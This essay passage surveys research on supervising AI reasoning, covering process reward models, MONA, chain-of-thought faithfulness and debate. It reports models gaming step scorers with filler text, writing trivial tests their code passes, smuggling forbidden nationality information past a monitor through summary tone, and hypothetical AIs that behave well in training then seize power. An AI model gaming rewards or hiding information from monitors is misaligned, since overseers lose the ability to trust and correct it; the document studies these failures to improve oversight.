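The researchers chose most of these solutions because their current process reward model rated them highly even though the final answers were wrong, which meant the model had missed a mistake in each. In a simulation, choosing solutions this way made labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random. Only 14.2% of the solutions ended in a right answer, but 73.1% of the steps were correct, so a scorer that approved every step would agree with people nearly three-quarters of the time. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that this imbalance trains scorers to give plausible steps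 too much credit. Lightman and colleagues had noticed a slight bias of this kind in their own model, so when they used it to label steps for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the model gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

The process reward model chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry and mathematics exams, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, respectively.

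These comparisons aren't entirely fair, because the outcome reward model learned from about ten times as many solutions, while the process reward model learned from carefully selected ones. The researchers therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using their large process reward model instead of humans to label them. The models trained on step labels still did better at every amount of data. The researchers concluded that Uesato and colleagues had found similar answer accuracy with both kinds of label because they had used too few step labels to show the advantage.

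The experiment behind OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) trained only the scorer. The model that wrote the solutions never received the scores as a reward, although the announcement described a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and presented this as a safety benefit too. The test counted correct final answers, so it showed that judging steps helps to find them, but didn't measure how often the chosen reasoning was sound.

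### A correct step and a promising one

Human labels are expensive, so most later work has tried to do without them. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes one of the best-known alternatives, Math-Shepherd, which reduces the cost by having a model continue the solution from each step. *MM-PRM* (2025) gives the usual scoring rule for such methods:

score of a step = continuations that reach the right answer ÷ continuations tried

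This measures how promising a step is, not whether it is correct. In the fraction problem, the line 5x = 2(3x − 7) is correct, but if a weak model tries to finish from there eight times and makes an arithmetic mistake in six of them, the line scores 0.25. If the solution instead contains the miscopied line x/(3x − 7) = 3/5, and seven of eight continuations correct the fraction to 2/5, the false line scores 0.875.

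The score also depends on which model finishes the solution. A better model might raise the same correct line's score from 0.25 to 1. Small samples add noise. If half of all continuations succeed, an estimate from eight of them has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Tyrion's line about two days in a day would probably score very well even though it is wrong, because nearly every continuation from it leads to 12.

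Knowing which steps are promising would still save a solver most of the search. But a high success rate doesn't establish that a step follows from the earlier ones, which is what an overseer needs to know.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that such automatic labels still depend on the final answer. They can be less reliable than labels from people or AI judges, but keeping only the labels on which different methods agree helps. *SPRM* (November 2026), one attempt to refine the approach, trains a model to score whole solutions by their final correctness, then divides each score among the steps according to how much each contributed. It uses no human step labels, continuations or AI judges. However, a valid step that contributes nothing should get little credit, so the step scores reflect contribution as well as validity.

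### DeepSeek's objections

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned mathematics largely by being rewarded for right final answers. The report lists process reward models among the team's unsuccessful early attempts, for these reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
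- A learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Retraining the scorer to keep up costs more computing power.

The team added that its failures didn't prove the approach unworkable. Later experiments have given good reason for the worry, though "inevitably" is a strong word.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems with step scores as its only reward. One scorer, from Skywork, estimates the chance that a solution will eventually succeed, so the researchers used its score for the last step as the reward. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4%. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell from 0.641 to 0.472.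 The untrained model had scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain came from wording.

The other scorer, from Qwen, is designed to find the first wrong step, so the researchers used the minimum step score as the reward. Within 100 updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a human overseer who checked only validity would also have had to accept it.

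Tiwari and colleagues also searched for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly formatting and connectives such as "Therefore", raised the smaller Skywork scorer's average from 0.237 to 0.954. It worked nearly as well on new problems. The attack had little effect on a larger Skywork scorer and failed against Qwen's, but deleting the question lowered the Qwen scorer's average by only 0.07.

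The training test was harsh because the model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could solve hardly any of these problems at the start, so accuracy had little chance of rising, and because the reward did not depend on the final answer. The problem still appears in fairer tests that combine step and outcome rewards. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), which trained a model to edit videos, the step reward kept rising late in training while the outcome reward fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Phasing out the step reward between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for resembling human critics learned to repeat the same criticism repeatedly.

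Step scores therefore seem most useful for guiding a model early in training, or for choosing among solutions from a model that has not learned to exploit the scores. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly warns against relying on step scores as the main reward.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Rewarding final answers avoids using a scorer that a model can fool, but it does not penalize bad reasoning. For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students examined solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome-based rewards. On 146 competition problems, 80.1% of the answers were right, but only 39.7% of the solutions were sound. Among solutions with right answers, 49.6% were sound. The models got 13 answers right on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none of those 13 solutions was sound.

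The students counted a solution as flawed if its answer was a guess based on a few examples or its reasoning had a logical gap, so some of these solutions may have been incomplete rather than wrong. The study also included no models trained on step labels for comparison, so it shows that outcome training leaves a lot of bad reasoning in place, but not how much of it step labels would remove.

### DeepSeek's return to learned judges

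A proof has no final answer to match, so rewarding correct answers can't teach a model to write proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) described a model that learned to write proofs from a trained verifier's judgements.

Experts scored whole proofs instead of labelling every step. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, one with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The verifier had to list a proof's problems and predict the expert's score. If the expert gave s and the verifier predicted s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

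Under this rule, a verifier could still receive the full reward if it gave a bad proof the right score but criticised it for faults it didn't have. The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms too, and trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to do the same. Adding the meta-verifier's grade to the reward raised the average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate.

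The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Leaving aside a formatting requirement, its reward was

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score was high only if the writer predicted the verifier's score and described the proof's faults accurately. A writer that called a worthless proof perfect got 0, while one that admitted exactly what was wrong got 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment got 1, so the writer gained much more by fixing faults than by admitting them.

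As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of these faults, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and the team reports that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The procedure can still accept a flawed proof if every run of the verifier misses the same error.

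Experts judged that the finished model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The team had retrained its judge repeatedly as the writer improved, despite the expense described in the R1 report.

### Sending people only the hard cases

*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) still uses human judgements of steps, but more sparingly. Modern models write long reasoning full of abandoned attempts, so another model first condenses it into a short solution. The verifier then identifies the first wrong step, or reports that there is none, and explains why. Condensing the reasoning makes labelling much easier for people, but they would miss any mistake that the summary silently corrected.

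The team ran the verifier several times on each solution and sent experts mainly the solutions on which the runs disagreed. If three of eight runs flagged step 6, three found no error and two flagged step 9, the consistency score would be 3/8, and an expert would probably see the solution. Because a verifier may be consistently wrong, the team also sent experts a small share of solutions on which the runs agreed. After several rounds, the team had more than 40,000 expert annotations.

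On the team's own test, without access to the right answers, the verifier scored 83.1 for detecting flawed solutions, compared with 76.3 for Qwen3-Max-Preview, a much larger model. It correctly identified the step with the error, or recognised that there was none, 71.9% of the time, compared with 61.0% for Qwen3-Max-Preview. Some larger models were slightly better at locating errors on the older ProcessBench. Wu and colleagues also ran the verifier on a widely used training set whose solutions had all passed a final-answer check, and estimated that 7.0% were flawed. Guo and colleagues found a far higher rate, probably in large part because their problems were harder.

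### Step labels without people

By late 2026, researchers could get step labels for proofs without asking a person or relying on a final answer. *LeanPRM*, published in October, has a model write each step of a proof in both ordinary prose and Lean, a language for formal proofs. The model gets no feedback on whether Lean accepts its steps, so it can't repair its mistakes before they are labelled. If a Lean step fails, a second model classifies the error as one in the mathematics or only in the code. The method produced 152,005 labels on 10,634 proofs.

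The researchers trained the same small model once on these labels and once on PRM800K, with the same number of updates. Each row below uses its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Before training | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM's own test proofs | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
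| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

PRM800K consists of short-answer solutions from a 2023 model, while the LeanPRM proofs came from models released in 2026, so the comparison doesn't show that software labels steps better than people do. People's labels also did clearly better on ProcessBench, whose problems have short answers.

Many of the automatic "incorrect" labels are wrong. In a blind audit, an AI judge disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then discarded the kinds of failure that most often came from the Lean code, but in the two largest kinds they kept, the judge still considered 26 of 60 rejected steps sound. Lean checks the formal step exactly, but a correct prose step is still labelled incorrect when the model mistranslates it into Lean and the second model attributes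 the failure to the mathematics.

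## Does approving the written steps supervise the model's actual reasoning?

In the fraction problem with the answer 14, an overseer could judge any of the following:

- The derivation is the written argument, which runs from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 to x = 14.
- The plan is the way the model divided up the work: call the numerator x, set up an equation, then solve it.
- The computation is what happened inside the model as it produced each word.

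Stepwise checking supervises the written derivation directly. It supervises the plan only if the model writes the plan down and the overseer also asks whether it is a sensible way to do the task. It doesn't supervise the model's internal computation, because the same text could come from a model that solved the problem as written or from one that picked up the answer during training and then wrote equations leading to it.

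### When the derivation is enough

For a proof, it doesn't matter which of these happened, just as it didn't matter how anyone found the factors of 8,051. A valid proof is still valid even if the model wrote it to win trust it meant to abuse later.

A model that searches for persuasive mistakes makes the checking harder. But an overseer who starts from true premises and judges every step correctly will accept only true conclusions, whatever the model's motives. Most ways of supervising an AI can't guarantee this.

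The overseer learns that the conclusion is true but very little about how the model will behave on the next task. Similarly, you could safely use a dishonest mathematician's theorems if you checked every line of the proofs, but that wouldn't be a reason to trust the mathematician with your savings.

### Where valid steps can still mislead

A model often chooses which facts to start from. Suppose someone asks whether to take iron supplements, and two of six good trials found a benefit. A model that cites only those two can correctly conclude that at least two trials found a benefit. Both premises are true and the inference is valid, but the person will probably think the evidence for a benefit is stronger than it is.

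Leaving out true facts can't make the conclusion of a sound deduction false, because a claim that follows from some premises also follows from those premises plus any others. But the next inference, from "two trials found a benefit" to "you should take iron", is defeasible, meaning that it may be reasonable on present information but more information can overturn it. The other four trials might overturn it here, and an overseer who compares each claim only with the accepted ones won't see them.

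Other steps are good only if the model has a particular reason for taking them. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, imagines an AI that is trying to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors some cars use to measure distance. The AI says it isn't sure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for some laser pulses, and proposes buying the official safety standard for $225. The purchase is probably worthwhile if the AI really is unsure, but a waste if it already knows the answer.

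An overseer can't find out what the AI knows by learning about laser standards. They can ask whether they would be uncertain themselves, but they and the AI may each have worked out things the other hasn't.

### Ought's case for supervising process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, proposes supervising the plan as well as the steps. People would divide a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own, then judge how well a system did each one.

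Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that we often trust work before seeing how it turns out. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Programmers trust an algorithm because they can explain what each line contributes. Archaeologists date the first stone tools from the surrounding sediment, which they date from minerals that preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time.

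These examples depend on outcomes more than they seem to. Engineers tested the telescope's parts before launch, and geologists had to establish that the minerals are a reliable record. Understanding a process lets people apply what they learned from earlier, smaller outcomes to a case where they can't wait for the result.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also use the question about iron supplements. Their reader first clarifies the question, then searches for papers and keeps only randomised trials, or summaries of such trials, that address the question, cover similar people and have a low risk of bias. If any papers remain, the reader summarises them. If none do, the reader relaxes the question and searches again. An overseer can approve this plan before anyone opens a paper. Following the plan would also prevent the selective citation described above, provided someone checks that the search was complete.

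Their example of an AI that advises a business shows the difference between process and outcomes most clearly. An outcome-based adviser learns from profits, so it favours decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser learns to imitate decisions that look good beforehand to a person with AI tools for examining them. An intermediate version imitates people's decisions, but uses predicted long-term results to choose among several that look about equally good.

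Ought's main safety argument is about systems that game measurements. A capable enough outcome-based system will eventually tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is an easier way to score well than doing the job. Stuhlmüller and Byun think people can avoid this if they understand what each part of a system does and limit the amount of unreadable computation inside it.

Labelling the parts of a system does not ensure that each part does what its label suggests. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human examples, has a component called a dynamics network, which sounds like a model of how a game unfolds. But training adjusts all of MuZero's components together to win, so the dynamics network need not represent anything a person would recognise. A heading in a model's written plan could be just as misleading about the model's actual computation.

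### Replies to Ought

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that developers can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training all its parts together, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. To prevent this, they suggest that one part of a process-based system could reject any change that would blur the other parts' roles. A reader commenting on the post asks why anyone would include such a rule while under strong pressure to improve results. The reader thinks modular systems might win anyway because they are cheaper. For example, a company building a robotic arm could reuse a general vision system instead of training one from scratch.

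The comment about pressure looks perceptive now that DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models have learned largely from rewards for right final answers.

Ivan Vendrov doubts that complicated processes are easier to understand than systems optimised for an outcome. Vendrov could probably predict a machine-learning system's failures, knowing only the outcome it was optimised for and the environment it was optimised in, better than those of an equally good program with thousands of lines of human-written code. People might therefore do better to spend their limited attention on specifying the outcome.

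This objection is a good one against supervising a large, tangled process. It is weaker against checking deductions, because a reader of step 150 needs only the accepted claims that the step uses, and a theorem often has no separate outcome to specify. It also doesn't help with 30-year forecasts, where nobody can wait for the outcome.

### What happens between the printouts

Byrnes examines a version of process-based supervision that he learned from Holden Karnofsky, who credits the idea mainly to Paul Christiano. The AI thinks for a while and prints a step, such as a list of the technical approaches to lidar and the cost of their parts. Then it thinks again and prints the next step. People occasionally pick a printout at random, examine it carefully and use their verdict to train the AI.

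Nobody sees the thinking that produces each step the AI prints, so Byrnes at first considered the term "process-based" "almost a shell game". The approach is attractive because people seem to know what the AI is doing at every moment, since it is carrying out the last step it printed.

Ought would respond by keeping the unseen thinking short. Karnofsky's version doesn't require that. The AI could think for five hours in a way no human can follow and then propose sending an email. The version relies instead on these conditions:

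- While the AI thinks, it can't contact people or use the live internet, though it may read a stored copy.
- People audit a proposed step before anyone carries it out.
- The verdict changes only the thinking that the AI has done since its previous step.

If an AI slightly manipulates a colleague, nobody notices, and the project goes better as a result, training on the project's success would reinforce the manipulation. The AI might gradually become bolder and better at it. Karnofsky's conditions prevent this because training under them never rewards an action for its effects in the world. Byrnes agrees that this solves the problem, although the AI will still learn to make its proposals look better than they are.

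Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree about the remaining risk. An AI that predicts auditors' verdicts needs expectations about the future, because auditors have them, and Byrnes expects it to acquire preferences about the future too. It could then behave well throughout training and seize power when a good opportunity came. Karnofsky thinks this is noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes. Neither offers an experiment, and Byrnes warns that his view assumes future AI will learn roughly as human brains do, which may not apply to language models.

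His stronger complaint is that an AI trained this way might not achieve much. He compares it to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and the boss will then judge whether the email seemed like a good idea. Even a lazy employee cares a little about next week's meeting, but this one has no reason to care whether anyone reads the email.

Suppose such an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. An auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell whether this is an excellent question or one of many similar questions that would reveal nothing useful. Learning enough to tell could mean redoing much of the project.

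Checking a deduction is easier than auditing a plan, because the checker only has to judge whether each step follows. Auditing a plan requires judging whether it will help, and that kind of judgment is what makes proofs hard to find.

### How MONA stops training from rewarding plans across steps

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. In the discussion under a summary by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, the team confirmed to Byrnes that it was the idea he had described.

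The method addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Rewarding each step, as process reward models do, doesn't prevent this by itself. If training also credits early steps with later rewards, a model can learn to write an acceptable first step that enables cheating in the second.

Let rᵢ be the immediate reward for action i in a task with n actions. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

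rᵢ + E[rᵢ₊₁ + … + rₙ]

where E means the expected value. MONA replaces the future rewards with Aᵢ, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance. MONA removes an incentive for the model to plan ahead in ways the overseer doesn't understand, but it doesn't make the model's computation any easier to read.

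### Ten correct tests that tested nothing

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. The code's reward depended mainly on the share of the model's own tests that it passed.

After about 500 updates of ordinary training, the model had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its code passed all ten tests by returning whatever list it received, without sorting it.

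All ten of those tests were correct. The fault was in what the model had left out, so an overseer who checked only whether each test was correct would have approved them all.

A hypothetical example shows why MONA avoided this. The score for tests had a weight of 0.1. Suppose easy and demanding tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the code passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the demanding ones. Ordinary training gives a total of 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 for easy tests and 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for demanding ones, so it favours easy tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.09 either way, so training doesn't favour easy tests.

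The MONA model wrote more varied tests and simply sorted the list. It earned less reward in training than the ordinary model but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it, which makes the experiment partly artificial.

### A loan summary with a hidden message

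The second experiment used invented loan applications. The researchers set the correct decision to "accept" for every Welsh applicant and "reject" for every English one, so nationality always predicted it, while cash flow predicted it in 70% of cases. The model first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then made its decision from the summary alone.

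With ordinary training, the model rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored nearly perfectly, which should have been impossible without information about nationality. It was conveying that information through the tone of its summaries. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. Her summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was Welsh, but "very little disposable income" when the researchers changed only her nationality.

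This is probably the best demonstration that approving a written step can fail to supervise the reasoning. The summary passed the monitor and still carried the information the monitor was meant to keep out. But this doesn't show that monitoring taught the model to hide that information. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still conveyed it through tone. They suspect that the model tended to avoid the subject even before training.

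The MONA model got about 70% of decisions right, which is roughly the best possible without using nationality. Changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to its performance.

MONA stopped working when approval depended on results. In another version, the researchers rewarded each summary by how well a separate, fixed model decided the loan after reading it. The summariser learned to sway that model through tone, and the cheating returned. Because approval must ignore results, MONA also rules out labelling a step by continuing the solution to see whether it reaches the right answer.

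### What MONA costs

By design, MONA gives up strategies that people can't recognise as good in advance. In the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, its move 37 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and they expect it to be useful only when people can no longer trust their measures of success.

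The overseer's ability doesn't necessarily limit the model's, though. The researchers prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, a perfectly trained MONA model does at least as well as that expert. It can do better if it finds better individual actions than the expert would have chosen.

The model might learn actions that merely look good to the overseer. When a reader raised this worry, the team replied that such a model would probably be inefficient but not useless. An inattentive overseer might approve clicking on "Menu" when the aim is to book a table, but could then approve going back and clicking on "Book". This is reassuring about careless mistakes by fairly weak systems, but less so about a model that is better at persuading than the overseer is at judging.

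MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. Some models in the coding experiment wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, although a penalty for long programs discouraged this. The overseer therefore has to keep steps small enough to judge. Even then, a harmful plan might happen to look best at every step.

A third experiment tested longer sequences in a simple game on a grid. The model should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. It can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and pushing in both boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from the original team's published data, and adds a test in which trained classifiers replace the perfect overseer:

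| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The model with the learned overseer never cheated, but it also rarely did anything useful. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible, since the run lasted 1,536 steps and the original runs lasted about a million. The experiment doesn't show whether an imperfect overseer can teach a model to do the task without also teaching it to cheat.

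### Does written reasoning reflect what produced the answer?

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as information passing from the question into the reasoning and from there to the answer. The reasoning should include everything in the question that affected the answer, and changing the reasoning should change the answer. Without the second condition, a model could get the answer directly from the question and write a matching explanation that had no effect on it.

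A common test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that favours option B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. It also cites Chua and Evans, who found that reasoning models were more faithful than other models but far from perfect. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that the evidence for this advantage came from three models and from hints that tested only the models' tendency to agree with the user.

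*Lie to Me* also describes 2023 experiments in which Lanham and colleagues edited Claude models' reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. If a mistake inserted in step 3 leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably didn't depend on step 3.

Faithfulness seems to depend on whether the model needs to write its reasoning down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, who found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites a 2026 finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. These results are compatible because a model that can answer an easy question immediately does not need the extra text.

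Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended reading models' reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave, but warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that by December 2026 newer models were increasingly able to solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

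Whether the written steps match the model's actual reasoning matters more to someone looking for bad intentions than to someone checking a proof. A model that took its answer from a hint, or solved the problem silently, can still write a proof afterwards, and the overseer can check that proof like any other. But when a model recommends a purchase and then explains why, the overseer can check whether the reasons are good without learning whether they produced the recommendation.

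## Can the overseer check only a few of the steps?

An overseer who can't read a whole chain might check a random sample of its steps. If one step in a chain of 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 100 includes it 10% of the time. An overseer who misses a fifth of the wrong steps they read would catch it only 8% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching it, the overseer would have to read 950 steps without making a mistake.

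Sampling is much better at finding frequent errors. If 30 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, a sample of 100 includes at least one about 96% of the time. An overseer who finds nothing wrong in 100 steps can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of the steps are wrong. But a single wrong step can make the conclusion of a deduction false, whereas a few bad answers to an opinion survey hardly change the average.

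### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

Sampling would work if a single error damaged a large part of the text. For example, you could record the numbers 3 and 5 by listing the value of 3 + 5x for every x from 0 to 999, so the list begins 3, 8, 13. Changing the 5 to a 6 would make the list begin 3, 9, 15. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so changing either number, or both, changes at least 999 of the 1,000 entries.

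A reader can check a few random entries without a correct list by testing whether they fit together. On a straight line, for example, the entry for x = 20 is halfway between those for 10 and 30. Probabilistically checkable proofs extend this idea from two numbers to a whole proof and the rules it has to obey. If the proof breaks a rule anywhere, a large share of the possible tests fail.

The main result about probabilistically checkable proofs is the PCP theorem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes it as showing that if a computer can check solutions to a problem in polynomial time, those solutions can be encoded so that reading three random bits is a meaningful test. If each test exposed a bad proof half the time, a bad proof of any length would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 tests.

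Ordinary prose can't be rewritten this way, because the encoding needs an exact rule for what counts as a correct step, and nobody can write such a rule for a person's judgement that one sentence follows from another. It also makes no sense to ask a person whether an entry in the encoded text "follows", because each entry mixes information from many steps, just as every entry after the first in the list above depends on both numbers. Complexity theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. They showed in 1994 that the PCP theorem fails for computations that consult arbitrary oracles.

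### Letting an opponent choose the step

The overseer could also have another AI find the step worth checking. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each is rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this narrows a dispute. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six. She has to say how many are in each half, and claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob, her opponent, knows that the second number is wrong and picks that half. Alice now claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob picks the second range again. After two more rounds, she is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check some addition and notice that 15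 is 3 × 5. If the range went up to a billion, 30 rounds would be enough.

The same method works on a chain of deductions. For a chain of 1,000 steps, Alice states what she has established after every hundredth step. If the conclusion is false, at least one of these ten results is false, and Bob picks the block of 100 steps that leads to the first false one. Alice then states the results after every tenth step in that block, Bob picks a block of ten steps, and a third round leaves a single step for the overseer to judge. Each intermediate result must include every earlier claim that a later block uses, because otherwise a step could depend on something outside its block.

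An overseer who misses 20% of wrong steps would have an 80% chance of catching the error, because they have only one step to judge. Without Bob, the same overseer would have to read the whole chain to have the same chance. But Bob can also exploit false alarms. If the overseer would wrongly reject 5% of valid steps, a flawless chain of 1,000 steps contains about 50 that they would reject, and Bob will choose one of these if he can predict the overseer's mistakes.

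Irving and colleagues based their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and acknowledged that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In theory, a judge who reads one argument can settle problems in NP, which are those whose solutions are easy to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time.

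"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. A program had to identify a digit from a few pixels, which two competing agents chose. Their choices raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents couldn't lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested how they chose evidence, not whether they argued honestly.

### What doubly-efficient debate guarantees

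The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest debater might then have to try every possible reply to win, which no real system could do. Doubly-efficient debate, the subject of the 2024 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, removes this assumption for the honest debater.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole argument in T steps. Bob names one step he considers wrong, along with the earlier lines it uses, and a human judges whether that step is correct. Bob does nearly all the reading in this form of stepwise checking. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only a little faster than the work of solving the problem, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. Both results hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

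The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- An argument made of steps that people can judge must exist, and the AI must be able to write all of it out. If a model found an answer by a shortcut, and the version people could follow would take a trillion steps, the guarantee is no use.
- The debaters must be able to predict accurately what people would say about each step.
- Human judgement must be right. A mistake that every judge would accept gets through.

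People often disagree about a step, so another version of the protocol treats their answers as random. In one example, a researcher asks whether published studies show that caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob challenges her, a sample of people judge the study, and she wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to her estimate.

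This version works only if small shifts in opinion have little effect on the conclusion. If the probability of each answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion must change by no more than Kδ, and the number of human judgements grows with K². K is small for an average over many people's answers. But if a conclusion depends on all of 1,000 uncertain steps being right, K can be about 1,000, because the small doubts add up. The method saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps, T, which is about 32 for a 1,000-step chain. So for long deductions, the guarantee is useful mainly when people agree about each step.

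A constant number of judgements can still be large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires roughly 20 million samples of opinion on the disputed step. This is a worst-case figure that a tighter proof could probably reduce.

### A single prover with no opponent

Debate also requires two AI systems of similar ability that don't cooperate to fool the judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) asked whether one untrusted system could convince a much weaker checker without an opponent. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that no method can do this for every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, the checker has to verify them all.

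Chen and colleagues found two cases in which one prover is enough. In the first, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small share ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a model reports that 600 of 1,000 human judgements favour a proposal. If there is really no majority in favour, the model must have misreported at least 100 judgements, and checking 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported judgement.

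The prover first commits to its answers by sending a short summary (a checksum or hash, depending on the version), so that it can't change them after learning which ones the checker will examine. Ordinary interactive proofs then check the exact calculations that connect the answers. In the most efficient version for robust computations, the number of oracle questions grows only in proportion to 1/ε, but the guarantee holds only against cheating provers with limited computing power.

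In the second case, the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Like two different straight lines, two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so one question to the oracle is enough. Any database can be converted into this form, but there is little reason to expect people's judgements of written arguments to fit such a formula.

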